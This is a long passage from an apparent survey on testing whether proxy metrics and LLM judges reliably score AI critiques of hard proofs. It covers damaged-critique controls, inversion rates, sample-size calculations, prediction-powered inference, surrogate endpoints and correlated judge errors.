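Critiques attached to answers they weren't written for make a harder test when the two answers are similar. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak swapped complaints between unrelated answers, and their matching model accepted only 3 of 300. Swapping critiques between two flawed proofs of the same theorem would test the model more severely. The evaluator would first have to compare the experts' notes on both proofs, because models often make the same mistake twice, and the swapped critique would then be correct.

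A control's score shows how much credit a critic can get without reading the work, which is useful even when the metric is imperfect. Suppose the generic list scores 35% on both easy and hard proofs, while a critic scores 95% on the easy ones and 45% on the hard ones. The critic beats the list by 60 points on easy proofs but by only 10 on hard ones, so the metric provides very little information about the critic's performance on hard proofs. Pooling the two sets would hide this difference, so evaluators should run the controls on the hard items separately.

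### Damaging a good critique

A metric might reject the controls, which are all worthless, but still miss subtler faults. A known-order test covers these subtler faults. The evaluator takes something good, damages it in a controlled way, and checks whether the score falls.

The clearest example comes from a neighbouring field. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested metrics for explanations of statistical models. Each explanation is a set of curves, one for each input, showing how the model's prediction changes with that input. For example, a model of house prices might have a curve that rises with floor area.

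They damaged these curves either by adding random noise, from half to twice the curve's own spread, or by shuffling the values along each curve, which kept the same effects but attached them to the wrong inputs. They left the data alone because changing it would also change which explanation was right. On 13 real datasets, they counted how often each metric preferred the intact explanation, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

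| Metric | What it looks at | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing inputs changes the prediction as the explanation implies | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Max-sensitivity | How stable the explanation is when inputs change slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | How well the explanation accounts for small random changes to inputs | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
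| Sparseness | Whether a few inputs account for most of the effect | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the effect is spread over inputs | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Only the first two metrics tracked the known order. Infidelity did well with noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation as better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer consider shuffling the most important case because it makes an explanation worthless. They think infidelity mostly measures the size of the effects, which shuffling doesn't change.

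Sparseness and complexity consistently gave better scores to less accurate explanations. Noise tends to inflate the apparent effect of a few inputs, and both metrics favor explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. Neither was designed to measure accuracy, but evaluation suites report them alongside metrics that were, so a reader could easily take a better score to mean a better explanation.

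Max-sensitivity may have succeeded only because noise and shuffling both make a smooth curve jagged. A measure of stability could respond to that jaggedness regardless of accuracy, in which case a smooth curve that was completely wrong would pass. Selbæk and Hammer also tested their own metric, which rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation, and it did about as well as faithfulness correlation. When they used it to rank four explanation methods on undamaged explanations, its rankings had almost no correlation with max-sensitivity's (0.035). Two metrics can therefore both pass a known-order test and still rank methods very differently on real explanations, so at least one must be a poor guide to accuracy there.

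The same test is easy to build for critiques. A good critique of the proof about the circle might read: "The proof shows that any shortest curve must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists, so the last step doesn't follow." Swapping the two claims gives: "The proof shows that a shortest curve exists, but not that any shortest curve must be a circle, so the last step doesn't follow."

The second version is false in both halves. Yet it contains exactly the same words, so ROUGE-1 would give the two versions the same score whatever the reference said. This is the equivalent of shuffling a curve. Other edits would test for other weaknesses:

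| Change to the good critique | What the score should do | Metrics likely to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two claims | Fall | Verdict accuracy, shared words |
| Shorten it to "The last step doesn't follow" | Fall | Verdict accuracy, matching by location |
| Add a false complaint about arc length | Fall | Verdict accuracy, recall |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Stay the same | Shared words |

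People could disagree about how to rank the damaged versions, such as whether a vague but true critique is better than a specific one with a false complaint added. Selbæk and Hammer avoid this problem by comparing each damaged version only with the intact one, and evaluators of critiques can do the same.

The rewording in the last row is important if a model makes the edits, because edited text may read differently from the original. If harmless rewording lowers the score as much as real damage does, the metric is responding to the editing.

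Evaluators should start from critiques of hard proofs as well as easy ones. A judge that has the expert's note can usually tell which version of the circle critique is right by comparing sentences. Without the note, it has to work out what the proof established, so it could pass this test on school algebra and fail it on research mathematics. Checking for this requires one sound critique of each hard proof, which many benchmarks already have.

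### Expecting stronger models to do better

If nobody has a good critique to damage, researchers can use the models as the known order, and check that stronger ones score higher. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, turn this into a formula. Within a family of models, they assume that the one with more parameters is stronger. An inversion occurs when the larger model gets a question wrong and the smaller one gets it right. The inversion rate r is the number of inversions divided by the number of comparisons, and the benchmark's score is

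CAD = e^(−12r)

CAD stands for "capability alignment deviation", but a higher score is better. The score is 1 with no inversions, 0.55 when the inversion rate r is 5%, and 0.30 when r is 10%. Qian and colleagues treat any score above 0.6 as good, which means an inversion rate below about 4.3%. They tested 15 benchmarks with 11 models from four families. The scores ranged from 0.87 for a set of science questions to 0.23 (an inversion rate of about 12%) for a set about social situations.

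CAD can be high on hard cases even when the test can't separate the models. Suppose two models have the same ability, and each answers every question correctly with probability a, independently of the other. The inversion rate is then a(1 − a). If a is 50%, the rate is 25% and CAD is 0.05. If a is 2%, the rate is about 2% and CAD is 0.79, which counts as good. A very hard benchmark produces few inversions because the smaller model rarely gets anything right. Qian and colleagues also measure how far apart the models' scores are, which can help identify such a benchmark, but CAD should not be used alone on hard items.

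They also treat an inversion as a sign of a faulty question. That is often reasonable, as the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues showed. But an inversion can also reveal a real weakness in the larger model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's trouble with missing qualifications or the largest Qwen3 model's trouble with the flawed problems in *Soohak*. Deleting the inverted items would remove the best evidence that a more capable model can be worse at finding flaws.

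Qian and colleagues used their quality measures to select questions, keeping about 35% of them. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the gaps between them grew. Qwen3-32B's average rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while that of the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. Dropping questions on which small models beat large ones should widen the gaps in this way. The smaller benchmark takes less compute to run, but the wider gaps are not evidence of validity, because the selection helped produce them.

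Keeping the inverted items and investigating them is safer. Running the models several times will remove inversions that were due to luck. If most of the remaining inversions involve one type of flaw, such as omissions, the larger model may have a real weakness. An expert can check this by reading a few of them.

Even a metric that orders critics perfectly may be measuring how well they write instead of how well they find flaws. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to compare two critics that write equally well but differ in how well they can find flaws. One way is to run the same model twice and withhold information it needs from one run, as Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak did with the source passages. Quote overlap failed that test because it didn't rise when the passages helped the critic identify more errors. For a proof, an evaluator could withhold an earlier result that the flawed step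 misuses.

### How far apart should the models be?

An ordering test is also easier to pass when the two models are very different. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a simulation that contains no text. The simulation had 41 virtual models with true scores from 0 to 30 on each of 100 items, and each model was on average half a point better than the one before. Ten virtual judges estimated these scores with random errors. All ten judged 20 easy items accurately. Of the other 80 items, the best judge was unreliable on 8 and the worst on all 80.

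The table shows how often a judge gave the better model a score at least as high as the worse one's.

| Average gap between the models | Best judge | Third-best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64.8% | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| 2 points | 83.2% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| 5 points | 94.4% | 92.2% | 79.9% |

A result of about 80% could come from a good judge comparing similar models or from the worst judge comparing very different ones, so a fixed pass mark makes sense only if the evaluator knows roughly how far apart the models are. The t-test, a common significance test, was even less useful, because once the gap reached 2 points, the worst judge's scores also showed a significant difference between the models.

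Amram and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement. For each judge, they compared its ranking of the 100 items when scoring one model with its ranking when scoring the other. At the smallest gap, τ was 0.79 for the best judge and 0.48 for the worst, and τ changed much less as the gap grew. They suggest about 0.70 as a threshold for a good judge.

That threshold is safe only if real judges make the same kinds of error as the virtual ones. A judge that ignored the answers and scored how easy each question looked would give both models identical scores, and its τ would be 1. None of the virtual judges could fail this way, because each starts from the true score and adds errors to it. Iyengar's results for software bugs showed that real verifiers do respond to a problem's difficulty.

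The ordering test has a similar loophole. It counts a tie as a success, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 100%. Ties are rare in the simulation but common on a scale such as 0, 0.5 and 1. Counting each tie as half a success would close the loophole.

For critics, the most informative comparison is between models of similar ability, ideally on the hard items. Almost any metric would rank GPT-5.5 above a model from 2023, so that ranking is little evidence that a metric is valid.

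### Do separate scores measure separate things?

Many metrics break a judgement into criteria, such as whether a critique is correct, complete and clear. This helps only if the criteria measure different things and the overall verdict depends on them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) checked both conditions on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judge models, all now old, compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

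To see whether the verdict followed from the criteria, Feuer and colleagues predicted it from the five scores:

overall = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

Each f is the score on one criterion, and each β is the weight that fits the data best. A second version added squares and products of the scores, and the results use whichever version explained more of the variance. The share of variance in the verdicts that the criteria couldn't account for was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without.

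Some of the unexplained variance may be legitimate, because the judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A good judge might stress correctness in mathematics and style in a poem, which a single set of weights can't capture. Changing weights could plausibly explain a quarter of the variance, but an unexplained share of 90% suggests that the verdicts depended mostly on something else, including chance.

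The criteria also seemed to overlap. The rank correlation between most pairs was above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as the five criteria reducing to nearly one. If the criteria in a metric for critics overlapped this much, its scores for correctness and clarity might both reflect a general impression of the writing.

A high correlation isn't conclusive, because good answers may really be better in every way. Damaged critiques can help here too. Swapping the two claims in the circle critique makes it false but no less clear, so only the correctness score should fall. If the clarity score falls just as much, the judge isn't scoring the two separately.

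A low correlation can also mislead, because noisy scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Feuer and colleagues account for this with a ratio called HTMT, which divides the average correlation between items for different criteria by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each criterion. For example, if items for two different criteria correlate at 0.36 and items within each criterion correlate at 0.40, the ratio is 0.9, so the criteria are nearly indistinguishable despite the low correlation between them.

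The weak correlation between flaw-finding and problem-solving in *Soohak* suggests that they are separate skills. But noisy scores could also produce a weak correlation, so an evaluator would also want to know how well a model's results on half of the flawed problems predicted its results on the other half.

These checks have to use the raw scores. Arena-Hard Auto converts its judgements into a ranking of models, and after that conversion the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. That figure was so high because the conversion had averaged out most of the disagreement in the original judgements.

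### Does the critique lead to a better solution?

Another way to test a metric is to see whether the critiques it scores highly are more useful. *CriticEval*, an earlier benchmark, found that critiques with higher scores consistently led to larger improvements in the work. *RealCritic* (2025) scores usefulness directly, giving a critique credit if it leads to a correct solution.

*RealCritic* reports a human check of critiques from an older benchmark. It found that 81.3% had the right verdict, but 30.1% were of low quality, and 26.0% were of low quality despite having the right verdict. Most of the low-quality critiques would therefore have received full marks if scored only on their verdicts.

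However, the share of solutions that end up correct isn't enough. If half the solutions are right to begin with, a critic that changes nothing gets 50%, which is the baseline in *RealCritic*. A reckless critic that fixes 30 of 50 wrong solutions and ruins 30 of 50 right ones also gets 50%. *ReCrit* (2026), which describes a way of training critics, separates the four possible outcomes:

| | Solution ends up right | Solution ends up wrong |
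|---|---|---|
| Started right | Small reward | Penalty |
| Started wrong | Larger reward | Small penalty |

The last penalty is deliberately small because a large one would punish the model for problems it can't solve and could teach it to change answers blindly. An evaluator doesn't have to choose weights and can report all four counts instead.

A more serious difficulty is that whoever revises the solution may ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch. A strong solver could then make a useless critique look excellent. *RealCritic* checks for this afterwards.

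Selbæk and Hammer's study suggests how large such an effect can be. Their test rebuilds a model's predictions from an explanation. In one version, they left out the explanation and fed the model's own predictions through the same procedure. The fit was 0.781, nearly as high as the 0.805 to 0.823 for three real types of explanation, where 1 would be perfect.

Tests of critiques need the same kind of control. The solver should revise each solution with the real critique, with a misplaced one, and with none. If it corrects 40% of the wrong solutions with real critiques and 32% with misplaced ones, the content of the critiques accounts for about 8 percentage points. A weaker solver would widen this gap, but then the critique must not contain the answer, because the solver could copy it.

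On hard cases, a correct critique may lead to no improvement. The critic of the circle proof can point out in one sentence that the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. Supplying the missing argument is much harder, and a solver that can't do it will leave the proof unchanged. The critique would then get no credit, even though it identified the exact flaw.

### Does the critique lead to a better verdict?

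A test that measures only whether the verdict improves avoids this problem, because the reader doesn't have to repair anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes such a test on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In one condition, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

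The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Critic and judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
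| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and came mostly from the judge getting better at recognizing wrong answers. The changes in the last two rows are not significant. The paper concludes that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Since both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show whether each one is necessary.

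A simpler explanation for the gains may be that the judge copied the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that only copied would match the critic's score exactly, and would gain nothing from a critic no better than itself. The sampled transcripts count against pure copying, because these judges nearly always worked through the answer themselves, but they don't show how much the critic's reasons contributed. Replacing the reasons with misplaced ones while keeping the verdict would measure that contribution. If the judge still improved as much, the test would be another measure of verdict accuracy.

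A critic can also fail this test because of the judge or the prompt, rather than the quality of its critiques. When gpt-oss-20B was given critiques, it mostly summarised them instead of checking them, and another judge might have made better use of them. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without the critic. The result is therefore specific to a particular critic, judge and prompt. Evaluators comparing critics should keep the judge and prompt the same, and choose a judge that they know checks claims.

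The method takes little compute, since a single critique produced nearly all the benefit in the successful pairings, and further rounds of argument changed only 1 to 6% of the verdicts. But it requires knowing whether the judge's final verdict was right, and the study used tasks that a program could check. Research proposals and philosophical arguments can't be checked that way. For those, evaluators can still use misplaced and damaged critiques, since they can tell that a critique addresses the wrong proposal without knowing whether the proposal is any good.

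## How many expert labels does a demonstration on hard cases need?

Showing that a proxy metric works on hard cases usually takes a few hundred expert labels from those cases. Few benchmarks offer evidence of that quality. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% figure is generous, because the reviewers accepted as evidence even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

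### A design fixed in advance

Suppose a team uses an LLM judge to choose the better of two critiques of the same proof, and wants to know whether its choices are reliable on hard proofs. A sound test has five steps:

1. State the claim and the population. "On flawed proofs of research-level theorems by current frontier models, the judge prefers the same critique as experts more than 60% of the time" is a claim that could turn out false. "The judge works on hard proofs" is too vague to test.
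2. Sample the hard cases separately, at random from that population. A mixed sample may contain too few of them. The definition of "hard" shouldn't depend on where the judge or the critics fail, since that would distort their scores.
3. Have experts label each criticism without seeing the judge's choice. They decide whether it is true and whether it identifies a flaw that breaks the proof. A rule written beforehand turns these labels into a preference between the two critiques.
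4. Measure agreement within the hard group only, always comparing critiques of the same proof.
5. Decide in advance what would count as failure. Here the judge passes if the whole 95% interval lies above 60% and fails if it lies below. Otherwise the question stays open.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for LLM judges, includes questions about hard cases, validity tests and how the team decides when to stop tuning the judge. The stopping criterion matters because a team that rewrites the prompt until the judge passes has fitted the prompt to the labels, and needs new labels to test the judge.

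Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, add that evaluators should state which text each measurement uses. One of their examples is a score that used only the first 50 characters of each response to detect when one model refuses a request and another doesn't. Its AUC (the chance that a real case scores above a false one) was 0.985 against a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters, but 0.592, close to guessing, against a judgement of the complete responses. The models' stock opening phrases had determined both the score and the keyword label.

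The result depended on the labels for the complete responses, which were open to dispute. But Weon and Kang found a similar effect in a controlled question-answering test. The AUC against the proxy exceeded the AUC against correctness by 0.184 at 50 characters and by at most 0.045 from 120 characters onward. An expert who reads a critique without the proof could similarly agree with an LLM judge because both respond to a confident tone.

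### The sample sizes

If the proxy agrees with experts on a fraction p of n independent pairs, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) either way, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels. With p near 50%, the 92 pairs in TASTE give a margin of about 10 percentage points, and 385 pairs would give 5.

Often the aim is to show that the true rate p₁ differs from some reference rate p₀, such as chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

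n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| What the test should show | Pairs or items needed |
|---|---|
| A judge that agrees 60% of the time beats chance | 194 |
| The same, if 13% of the expert labels are wrong | 356 |
| A judge that agrees 70% of the time beats a 60% threshold | 181 |
| A critic that finds 50% of flaws beats one that finds 40%, if exactly one of them succeeds on 30% of the proofs | 233 |

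The last row uses a version of the formula for two critics tested on the same proofs. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one would succeed on half the proofs, and the test would need about 390 proofs. With 92 pairs, a test would have about a 50% chance of distinguishing a judge whose true rate was 60% from a coin toss.

These numbers hold only if the labels are independent, but criticisms of the same proof tend to be right or wrong together. If experts label m criticisms per proof and the labels within a proof have a correlation of ρ, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five criticisms per proof and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. A margin of error of 5 points then requires labels for 693 criticisms, spread over 139 proofs. The experts for Hard2Verify needed 90 minutes per solution, and at that rate reading the proofs would take about 208 hours.

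Collecting more votes on the same items doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges vote on pairs of answers, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs. In one category, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

### Why overall agreement can mislead

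Agreement across all items can overstate how well a metric chooses between candidates for the same item, as Iyengar found with software bugs. Landesberg (2026) measured this gap for ordinary chatbot responses in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

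| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| How often the judge picked the best of four | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement over random choice | 21.0% |

The within-prompt correlation uses only how far each response's score lies above or below the average for its prompt. To see how much it contributes to the overall figure, one can split the overall correlation in two:

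r = r_between √(B₁B₂) + r_within √(W₁W₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance in the two sets of scores that lie between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within them. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The within-prompt part is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt.

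Adding deliberately bad responses raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the share of possible improvement to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses.

The problem came partly from ties, which made up two thirds of the judge's comparisons because it used only about 20 different scores. On 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which response was better raised the share of possible improvement it achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget. The problem was also smaller with better judges. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement.

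The reference scores are a proxy for quality, so the exact figures may not carry over to expert labels, but the same reasoning applies. A metric that gives every critique of a difficult proof a low score will correlate with expert grades if critics usually do badly on difficult proofs. The evaluator needs at least two critiques of each proof to detect this.

Comparing the metric with an established benchmark instead of with expert labels has a similar weakness. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should if reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different things. Some benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Ranking models by accuracy on BBQ,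 a social bias benchmark, gave results closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Two benchmarks for critics could therefore agree because both use multiple-choice questions, or because both reward general ability.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expert ones

Evaluators can stretch a small set of labels by using them to estimate how wrong the proxy is. The method's name is prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe its basic form, in which the proxy scores N items and experts label n others that the proxy also scores:

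estimate = average proxy score on the N items + average of (expert label − proxy score) on the n items

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to know what share of a critic's objections are real. An LLM judge accepts 72% of 2,000 objections. The judge and a group of experts then both review another 100 objections, and the judge accepts 70 while the experts accept 60. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 10 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62%.

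How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts'. Suppose both accept 56 of the 100 objections, only the judge accepts 14, only the experts accept 4, and both reject 26.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Worth how many expert labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | ±2.0 points | Not comparable, because it is biased |
| Experts alone | 60% | ±9.6 points | 100 |
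| Basic correction | 62% | ±8.3 points | 133 |
| Weighted correction | 61% | ±7.6 points | 159 |

The interval computed from the judge's scores alone is narrow but wrong, because using 2,000 scores reduces random error but not bias. The weighted version of the method multiplies every proxy score by a number λ, which is smaller when the judge is less informative. The best λ is Cov(expert, proxy)/[(1 + n/N)Var(proxy)], here 0.63. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the expert labels, λ is zero and the method uses only the expert labels.

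The correction is unbiased only if the labelled items are a random sample of the population being evaluated. If the judge overrates objections to easy proofs by 2 points and objections to hard proofs by 20, a correction based on labels from easy proofs will leave 18 points of error on hard ones.

Removing a suspected bias without expert labels is even riskier. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that a judge recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. People also preferred the longer summaries on that dataset. Longer critiques might tend to be better too, and only expert labels could show whether they are.

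### The limit on what correction can save

How much a proxy can reduce the number of expert labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between proxy scores and expert labels on the items in question. With unlimited proxy scores, each expert label is worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used without the proxy.

A judge saves fewer expert labels on hard items if it is less accurate there. Suppose a critic is right on 60% of both easy and hard items, and a judge marks its work correctly 95% of the time on easy items but only 70% of the time on hard ones, whether the critic was right or wrong. Each expert label used with the judge is then worth up to 5.1 expert labels used alone on easy items, but at most 1.2 on hard ones. With 200 expert labels, the evaluator would have the equivalent of up to about 1,020 on the easy items but only about 240 on the hard ones.

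Dorner and colleagues proved a general limit for answers scored as right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method that uses only the expert labels and proxy scores can make each label worth more than two labels used alone, however many proxy scores are available.

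Suppose a critic is right on 90 of 100 items and the judge marks 10 incorrectly. The judge is most helpful if it spots all 10 of the critic's mistakes and wrongly rejects 10 good critiques. Even then, half its rejections are wrong, and 100 expert labels combined with its scores give at most the precision of 180 expert labels alone. If the judge accepts everything, it still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its scores don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

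The theorem requires the evaluated model to be right at least half the time, but its limit can also cover critics that fail on most hard items, because swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, the limit applies to a critic that is right only 30% of the time if the judge agrees with the experts on 50% to 70% of items. In both cases, the judge agrees with the experts no more often than someone who gives every critique the same mark.

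Dorner and colleagues usually found gains below a factor of two in their experiments, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it evaluated. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers raised the gain, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The clear exceptions involved strong judges evaluating much weaker models.

The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, as when a model matches critiques to an expert's note on a proof. But an expert has to read each new proof to write its note, so this saves expert work only when many critics are tested on the same annotated proofs.

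Later work improves on the method but still needs expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to the difference between two systems on the same items. This saves about ρ² of the expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's differences and the experts' differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. The result proved by Dorner and colleagues doesn't directly cover such differences, but a metric that mostly tracks the difficulty of the proof being checked will save few labels, because both critics face the same proof. Saving labels also doesn't show that a metric is valid. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric that consistently preferred the worse critic would save just as many.

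The theorem does not apply to the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), because the method allows some bias. It estimates the judge's error rates from the labelled items and restricts them to a plausible range, which makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. Grouping items by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. Roughly 43% more labels would achieve the same reduction, so 200 labels could be as useful as about 290.

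### What medicine asks of a stand-in

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as strokes or deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. In the version that *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* applies to a cancer trial, this requires four things:

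1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the outcome.

For critics, the "treatment" is replacing one critic with another. The fourth criterion means that once we know the proxy score, we learn nothing more about a critique's quality from knowing which critic wrote it. Verdict scoring fails this criterion because a correct rejection from an overly strict critic is less likely to be based on the real flaw.

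Prentice's criteria have proved hard to use. A single trial rarely has enough patients to verify the fourth one, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria can wrongly suggest that a treatment helps. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. The same could happen when a critic is given a harsher prompt. Critics with a high TNR might usually find more flaws, but the prompt could raise TNR by making the critic reject everything on trivial grounds.

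Researchers therefore also compare effects across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For blood pressure, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with larger reductions in cardiovascular disease. Many surrogates predict the outcome less well. In a review of cancer trials that the paper also cites, 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with effects on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85.

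Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this approach to language model products. Schultzberg treats each change to a product as a trial and asks whether its effect on an offline test predicts its effect on users. The paper proves that a metric can satisfy this standard completely and fail Prentice's criteria, or the reverse. For critics, each comparison between two versions would give one data point, pairing the difference in proxy score with the difference in expert-graded flaw-finding.

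Mixing different kinds of change is one mistake that could make that plot misleading, because it can create a relationship that neither kind has on its own. If every new model raises both scores a lot and every new prompt leaves both about the same, the pooled points form a line, even if the proxy can't be used to pick the better of two new models or two new prompts. Schultzberg gives an example in which neither group has a relationship but the pooled R² (the share of variation in one effect that the other accounts for) is 0.81.

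Noise, by contrast, hides real relationships. If critics' true flaw-finding rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and experts grade 100 items per critic, the standard error of each measured rate is also about 5 points. About half of the observed variance is then noise, so the measured R² will be about half its true value. With 400 items per critic, it would be about four fifths of its true value.

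If a judge's accuracy differs between two versions, the measured effect can have the wrong sign. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of good outputs from the old version but only 87% from the new one, so a real improvement of 2.0 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Testing more items makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Critics are easier to compare in one respect, because every critic can review the same proof, while a patient usually receives only one of the treatments. But deaths are easier to record accurately than the quality of a critique. Developers can also train a critic directly on the proxy, which may change the relationship that earlier comparisons established. The biggest difficulty is that there are too few comparisons. Even with 200 past changes, Schultzberg's decision rule exceeded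 its 5% target for harmful approvals in 13% of simulated histories. Eleven critics form 55 pairs, but the pairs reuse the same eleven sets of results, and models from one family aren't independent either. Until researchers have many more comparisons, testing the metric directly on labelled hard cases is more practical.

### When the labels come from another model

A stronger model used in place of experts may make the same mistakes as the proxy. Suppose the proxy and the stronger model each choose the better of two critiques 70% of the time on hard cases. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would agree on about 82%, and the proxy would look much more accurate than it is.

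The value of 0.56 comes from Hossain and colleagues, who measured it for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but when they erred they often did so together. A common way to express this is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The three frontier models were worth 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. Combining frontier and weaker models gave more independent votes, but the majority vote of eleven such judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. Independence alone doesn't make up for lower accuracy.

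Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Two thirds of the items had medium or high human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, although people also disagree about hard critiques.

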